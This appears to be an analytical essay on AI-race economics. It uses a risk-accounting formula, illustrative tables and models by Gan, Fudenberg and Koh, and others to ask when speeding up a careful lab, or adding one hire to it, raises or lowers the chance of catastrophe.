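The accord has no penalties and does not mention how fast companies may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

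Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what such an accord could achieve if its audits led labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% of compute to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would offset part of the added safety by racing harder, raising their research from 50% of compute to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. Audits might also catch dangerous models directly, which the model does not cover. The accord was barely two months old in early December, too recent to show whether it has changed any lab's behavior.

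### What a short timeline does to rivals' reactions

None of these models was built to compare AGI arriving in one year with AGI arriving in ten. The table shows what a competitor can change in each model and how the model includes time.

| Work | What competitors can change | How time enters |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety precautions | It does not |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Split of resources between speed and safety | AGI's expected date follows from the firms' choices |
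| Gan | Share of compute for research | Length of takeoff |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, at every moment | How far safety lags behind, and how fast it advances |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Safe or Unsafe, each round | Random ending, with the same odds for everyone |

Gan's model is the only one with published results for different takeoff lengths. If the prize rewards a head start as much as before, racing labs put 33% of their compute into research when a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, 50% when it lasts 18 and 95% when it lasts 12 or less. Each month of a short takeoff is more dangerous, so a lab that hurries is exposed to that danger for less time, which offsets part of the benefit of waiting for more safety research. These results concern the length of takeoff, which can be short even if takeoff begins in ten years.

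Fudenberg and Koh's model can represent faster AI progress directly. In its simplest version, the danger is constant whenever the leading firm is beyond the safety threshold. With the profit figures from one of their examples, and safety advancing at half the top speed of AI development, only racing is possible when the danger is below 0.5 per unit of time, and only pacing when it is above 1. At a danger of 0.9, the firms could settle on either. If AI development becomes twice as fast while safety research and the danger per month stay the same, each month of racing brings twice the progress for the same danger. Measured against the new pace, the danger is 0.45 and safety advances at a quarter of top speed. The lower limit rises to 0.75, so only racing is possible.

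That result depends on the danger being constant. If the danger grows as the leading firm moves further beyond the threshold, pacing still holds after the doubling in this example, but with less margin. Either way, a faster field makes mutual restraint harder unless safety research speeds up too or the firms come to see the danger as greater. The September statements suggest that fear can rise quickly, but AI research was also accelerating that month, which made restraint harder.

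Short timelines also limit how rivals can respond to a careful lab's success. If AGI is 15 months away, few new chips would arrive in time, so a rival would mainly shorten its tests or move compute from safety research to capabilities. More of the harm from its response would then come from less careful development, and less from AGI arriving sooner.

A shortened test also adds more risk when the model is more dangerous. Suppose a careful lab's extra speed creates a 5% chance that a rival skips a test on its next major model, and the test would have halved that model's chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is 4% without the test, skipping it adds 2 percentage points, and r is 5% of that, or 0.1 points. If AGI is ten years away and the next model's chance is only 0.1%, r is 0.0025 points, 40 times smaller. These figures are invented, but r rises with the model's danger whatever the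 exact values.

The long timeline has a drawback in that example, because a rival that skips a test once may never bring it back, and its later, more dangerous models would also go without it. Still, ten years give employees, customers, insurers and legislators time to make the company restore the test. If the company starts skipping it in the last year before AGI, it will probably still be skipping it when AGI arrives.

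## When do the benefits of the added speed outweigh its costs?

Speeding up a careful lab reduces risk when q × g, the gain from making that lab more likely to lead, is larger than m × v, the harm from lost time, plus r, the harm from rivals' reactions. The value of v comes from the readiness curve and depends on when AGI arrives and how long preparation takes. The other inputs below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

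### AGI in fifteen months

Suppose an investment in a careful lab brings AGI forward by a week from month 15 (m = 0.25). It raises the lab's chance of leading by 2 percentage points (q), and the developer that would otherwise have led is 10 points riskier (g). Rivals do not react, so r is zero. The benefit is 2% of 10 points, or 0.2 points of risk. The push helps if a month of preparation is worth less than the break-even value:

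v = q × g ÷ m = 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8 points

In McAleese's linear model, a month of alignment research lowers risk by about 0.08 percentage points, and the benefits of the added speed clearly outweigh its costs. The readiness curve can give a much larger reduction per month. Converting readiness into risk also requires assuming that a catastrophe is 40 percentage points more likely if AGI arrives before the world is ready.

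- If preparation needs about two years, a month adds 2.5 points of readiness at month 15, so v is about 1.0. The lost week costs 0.25 points against a benefit of 0.2, and the push does slight net harm.
- If preparation needs about ten years, a month adds 0.016 points of readiness, so v is about 0.006. The lost week costs 0.002 points, and the push lowers risk by almost the full 0.2.

The two-year case is close enough that small changes in the assumptions would reverse the result. If being unprepared added 30 points of risk instead of 40, the push would help a little.

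The ten-year case's strong support for speed depends on the assumption that the careful lab would still be 10 points safer when the world has a 0.3% chance of being ready. There are reasons to doubt that. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for a responsible company that is 1–12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. Even so, "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", and the roadmap predicts that real companies will behave much less reasonably. Carlsmith thinks the best available plan relies on either getting lucky or having AI systems solve alignment quickly, under heavy commercial and geopolitical pressure. Luck of that kind would depend little on which company was ahead. If g is only 1 point in such a world, the benefit of the push falls to 0.02 points, which almost any harm left out of the sum could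 outweigh.

### AGI in seven years

With AGI at month 84, the same kind of push might remove half a month (m = 0.5). A lasting speed-up that removes a week from 15 months would remove about six weeks from 84, while a one-off gain would remove a week or less, so half a month is an intermediate estimate. The table keeps q at 2 points and gives the change in risk in percentage points. A plus sign means the push does net harm.

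| AGI arrives | Preparation needs | g | v | Cost of lost time | Benefit | Change if r = 0 | Change if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 15 | Two years | 10 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Month 15 | Ten years | 10 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Month 15 | Ten years | 1 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.02 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| Month 84 | Two years | 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
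| Month 84 | Ten years | 10 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Month 84 | Ten years | 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.02 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

Short timelines alone do not determine whether marginally accelerating the AI race is helpful or harmful. For someone who thinks two years of preparation would be enough, an acceleration that helps if AGI is due in month 84 becomes slightly harmful if it is due in month 15. The same change in timeline makes a harmful acceleration slightly helpful for someone who thinks preparation needs ten years and that no lab would be much safer than another.

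Adding 0.1 points for rivals' reactions makes the push harmful instead of helpful in two cases, both with ten years of preparation: month 15 with g at 1, and month 84 with g at 10. The 0.1 comes from the earlier example of a rival that might skip a test. That example's figure for a distant AGI is 0.0025, and with it the push at month 84 with g at 10 would still help. If Amodei is right that a careful lab's success makes its rivals safer, r might be −0.1, and the push would then help in every row, though only barely in the last.

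A two-point increase in the careful lab's chance of leading may also be too high an estimate if AGI is far off. Suppose the standard deviation of the gap between the labs' arrival dates grows in proportion to the wait, from four months at month 15 to about 22 months at month 84. Gaining half a month would then raise the careful lab's chance of leading by slightly less than one point. That would turn the month 84 case with ten years of preparation and g at 10 from a small gain into a small loss.

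### Why v and g cannot be chosen separately

The argument that added speed does little harm when timelines are short requires a small v and a large g. An extra month must make little difference, while the leader's precautions must still matter a great deal. These conditions are in tension. If so much work remains that an extra month would achieve almost nothing, a careful leader's precautions will probably achieve little too. If the work is nearly complete, who leads matters only if the other leader would ignore known solutions. Both v and g tend to be largest between these extremes.

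In a model of three racing labs, Gan finds that v, the value of an extra month, rises and then falls as safety research becomes more productive. At first each month removes more of the danger ahead, but eventually little danger remains. If safety research makes no progress, an extra month has negative value, because it only prolongs the world's exposure to dangerous models.

The link becomes exact if the careful lab's advantage is measured in months of preparation. Suppose that having the careful lab in front reduces risk as much as giving the world k more months to prepare. When k is small, g is about k × v. With r at zero, the sum becomes:

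change in risk = v × (m − q × k)

The current value of a month affects how much the push helps or hurts, but not which it does. The push helps if k is more than m ÷ q = 0.25 ÷ 0.02 = 12.5 months. The exact threshold is lower because both readiness curves get steeper after month 15. It is about 9 months if preparation needs two years and 9.5 months if it needs ten years.

In Gan's model of pauses, a lab that moves its capabilities compute into safety research learns about 2.2 times as fast, so it would need a lead of about four months, all spent on safety, to gain the equivalent of nine months of ordinary preparation. The leading American labs are probably closer together than that, so the careful lab would have to make up the difference by taking more care before it used its lead, for example by protecting its models from theft.

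With AGI at month 84 and ten years of preparation, the requirement rises to about 18 months, because the push takes away twice as much time and raises the chance of winning by the same 2 percentage points. The strongest argument that short timelines make speeding up less harmful is that a week can decide a close race that is almost over, while losing that week does little harm to preparation that could not finish in time anyway.

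Rivals' reactions weaken that case because r does not shrink as v does. With r at 0.1 and AGI arriving at month 15, the careful lab's leadership has to be worth about 12 months of preparation if two years of preparation would be enough, and almost six years if ten are needed. When the world is far from ready, a few months of lead can't make up for even a small loss of caution among rivals.

### How the inputs compare with published figures

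No published work seems to estimate the whole sum, but a few give figures close to one of its terms.

| Term | Illustration | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| v, value of a month | 1.0 or 0.006 points | 1.3 to 2.9 points, from Gan's two models |
| q, extra chance of leading | 2 points for a week | 0.4 points for a week, from Gan |
| g, extra risk under the alternative leader | 10 or 1 points | 30 to 40 points, from Forethought, for China and a different danger |

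Gan derives v from the cumulative hazard, a measure of danger that adds up over takeoff. In Gan's baseline, full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and one more month of takeoff lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Multiplying that by the 25% chance of survival gives a reduction in risk of about 2.1 percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, an extra month lowers the hazard by 0.017 and the risk by about 1.3 points.

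Both values are above the break-even of 0.8. Losing the week would raise the risk by 0.52 or 0.32 points, so the push would break even only if the alternative leader were 26 or 16 points riskier, respectively.

The 2.9-point figure comes from Gan's other model. That model uses the AI Futures Project's example, in which government caps on each company's risk lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats the caps as a 12-month pause, so the average reduction is 35 ÷ 12, or about 2.9 points a month.

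The two models share most of their inputs, so their agreement is weak evidence. Both also describe months during takeoff, and a month lost before takeoff may be worth less.

Gan's results also depend on the length of takeoff. At the usual research speed, a month is worth about 1.2 points when full-speed takeoff lasts nine months, 2.1 points when it lasts 18 and 2.6 when it lasts 36. Losing a month matters less in a fast takeoff because, in this model, hurrying shortens a more dangerous period, but the loss still exceeds the break-even value.

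The published figure for q is much less favourable to speed than the illustration. Gan assumes that a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the main commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Near equality, a one-month lead adds about 1.7 points to that chance, and a one-week lead adds about 0.4. In the same model, one lab finishing a week sooner adds about 0.17 points of risk, because its rivals' timing does not change. If winning the prize were the same as leading, finishing a week sooner would reduce total risk only if the alternative leader were more than 40 points riskier.

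A lab that builds AGI a week before its rivals may not make the most money, because customers can switch to a later model. Gan also chose how strongly the prize rewards a head start so that racing labs in the model would put half their compute into research. The 0.4 follows from that choice, and nobody has measured it.

The closest figures for g compare countries. In Forethought's estimates, both researchers put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China wins the race or gains a decisive advantage. One of them put it at 10–20% for the United States, which is 30 to 40 points lower. These estimates cover the risk of people seizing power, so they can't simply be substituted for the risk of losing control of AI.

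The same researcher gave the United States a 95% chance of winning if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 80% if by 2035 and 50% if by 2045. If a careful American lab's extra chance of leading came from each rival in proportion to that rival's own chance, China would add about 1.5 to 2 points to g in 2027, 6 to 8 in 2035 and 15 to 20 in 2045. On these numbers, the case for speeding up an American lab to beat China is weakest when timelines are short.

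Forethought's adjustment for how good the future would be does not change the sign of the sum, because it scales every term by the same factor.

In Wiblin's interview, Karnofsky says that an exit by everyone who shares his worries would do harm overall, which implies that he thinks q × g is larger than m × v + r. But the departure of a whole group might matter more than its members' separate contributions suggest. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious public developer that joins the race can improve welfare in some environments, so whether joining helps also depends on the conditions.

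### One hire

Suppose a careful lab with a thousand researchers recruits one more from outside AI, who works only on making models more capable. By the earlier estimates of what 0.1% more research labour does, AGI arrives four or five hours sooner. That is about a fortieth of the lost week in the base case. If the hire also accounts for a fortieth of the lab's extra chance of leading and of rivals' reactions, the sum becomes:

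change in risk = (m × v + r − q × g) ÷ 40

Dividing every term by 40 makes the answer smaller but cannot change its sign, so if the whole push does harm, this person's share of it does too. Carlsmith similarly writes in a footnote that someone who joins a company should by default expect to strengthen whatever the company is already doing. He adds that the person's own work can outweigh this if it pushes in a better direction.

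For the hire, that means the split between speed and safety work. Suppose 1,500 people contribute equally to the world's preparation. By month 15, one more full-time safety researcher would add 15 ÷ 1,500 months of the whole group's work, or about seven hours. The table compares the results in chances of a catastrophe per million, where 100 per million is 0.01 percentage points. AGI arrives at month 15 in every case.

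| Case | All speed work, r = 0 | All speed work, r = 0.1 | Half speed and half safety, r = 0.1 | All safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of preparation, g = 10 | +12 | +37 | −31 | −99 |
| Ten years of preparation, g = 10 | −50 | −25 | −13 | −0.6 |
| Ten years of preparation, g = 1 | −5 | +20 | +10 | −0.6 |

If preparation needs two years, a hire who spends more than about 27% of their time on safety reduces risk overall, counting rivals' reactions. If preparation needs ten years, safety research adds almost nothing by month 15, and the hire's effect depends mostly on g and r. On McAleese's line, which gives credit for partial preparation, a full-time safety researcher would reduce risk by about 8 in a million, but a hire who splits their time equally would still increase risk overall when g is 1.

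These figures also assume that every developer uses the safety research. If the lab keeps it private and has a one-in-three chance of leading, the 99 falls to 33, and the half-and-half hire in the two-year case does about as much harm as good. Publishing would restore the benefit only if rivals adopted the work. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* considers an extreme version, in which a responsible leader stops improving its models, lets others overtake it and gives its safety work to whoever is ahead. It argues that competitors might well fail to use that work, but admits that this belief could be self-serving. Safety work can also speed up capabilities, as critics said of RLHF, and the time the hire spends on such work should count as adding speed.

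Where the hire comes from matters as much as what they do. If the careful lab recruits a capabilities researcher from an equal rival, AGI arrives about when it would have anyway, but the lab gains twice as much ground on that rival. With g at 10, risk falls by about 100 in a million.

Recruiting from a safety organisation can increase risk overall. Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety field, and Karnofsky told Wiblin that outside groups can have as much impact as a frontier company. In the two-year case, moving a full-time safety researcher from an outside group to capabilities work at the careful lab gives up a risk reduction of 99 in a million and adds a risk of 12 in a million, even if rivals do not react.
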